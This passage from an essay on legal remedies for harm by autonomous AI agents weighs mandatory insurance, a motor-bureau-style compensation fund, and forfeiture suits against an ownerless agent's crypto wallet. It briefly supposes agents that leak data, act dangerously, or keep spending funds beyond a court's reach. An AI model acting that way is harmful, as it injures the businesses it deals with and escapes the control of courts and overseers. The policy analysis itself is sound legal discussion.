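The consultant's company is unlikely to buy insurance voluntarily. A fair premium for $1 million of cover would be at least $1,000 a year with the safeguards and $10,000 without them. The company would spend $3,000 a year on the safeguards and insurance together to avoid an expected loss of $200. If the law required the insurance, the company would buy the safeguards, because they cost $2,000 a year and would cut its premium by $9,000. Victims would also have an insurer to pay them. Nearly every American state requires drivers to have insurance for similar reasons.

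Requiring insurance works only if insurers can tell careful operators from careless ones. The startup AIUC combines insurance with safety standards and independent audits, in which testers try to make an agent leak data or act dangerously. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC's prices reflect how safe the agent is. If insurers cannot judge the risk well, they may charge everyone the same, which would remove the reward for being careful, or refuse to sell cover. If nobody sells cover, a legal requirement to buy it would amount to a ban. An insurance requirement would also do little about disasters larger than any insurer's limit.

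Someone has to check that operators are insured. Model providers and card networks could ask for proof of insurance before serving an agent, much as states do before registering a car, but an operator who wanted to hide would still avoid those companies.

When an uninsured or unidentified driver injures somebody in Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau pays, using a levy on all motor insurers. A similar fund could compensate people harmed by untraceable agents. A $2 levy on each of the purchasing agent's 50,000 customers would raise $100,000, enough for eleven losses like the joinery's. Careful customers would pay for strangers' misconduct, and the fund would not deter anyone who stayed anonymous. It would also need strict rules against false claims, because a business could blame an imaginary agent for its own mistakes. But it is the only one of these remedies that would reliably compensate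 a victim when there is no defendant.

### Seizing property without a defendant

The law sometimes allows a case against property instead of a person. A supplier whom a ship's owner has not paid can have the ship arrested in port and sold, even if the owner is abroad. In American civil forfeiture, the government likewise sues property that it connects to a crime. It must publish a notice so that anyone with a claim can come forward. If nobody does, the government wins by default.

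Prosecutors have already used this procedure against cryptocurrency. In October 2025 they asked a court in Brooklyn for about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth around $15 billion, from an alleged scam network whose leader was still at large. The procedure could also work against an ownerless agent's wallet. *Van Loon* should not prevent it, because somebody can own coins even if nobody can own the program that pooled them.

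The joinery would probably not receive the money automatically. Forfeited property goes to the government, and victims have to ask the Justice Department for a share. Congress could instead let victims sue an agent's wallet directly, as suppliers can sue a ship.

Forfeiture has a poor reputation in the United States, and it is partly deserved. Police have taken cash from people who were never charged with a crime, and many agencies keep part of what they seize. An owner who cannot afford a lawyer may lose property by failing to respond. The owner of an agent's wallet might likewise not know that the agent misbehaved or that a case has begun. A forfeiture law for agents should therefore give owners plenty of time to claim their property and send the proceeds to victims, not the police.

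A court also needs some way to take control of the property. It can do this through a bank, an exchange or a stablecoin issuer, because it can punish these companies if they refuse its orders. If the agent holds bitcoin and only its software has the private key, investigators need to get the key, usually by finding the computer that stores it. Otherwise the agent could keep spending the money even after the joinery won its case against the wallet.
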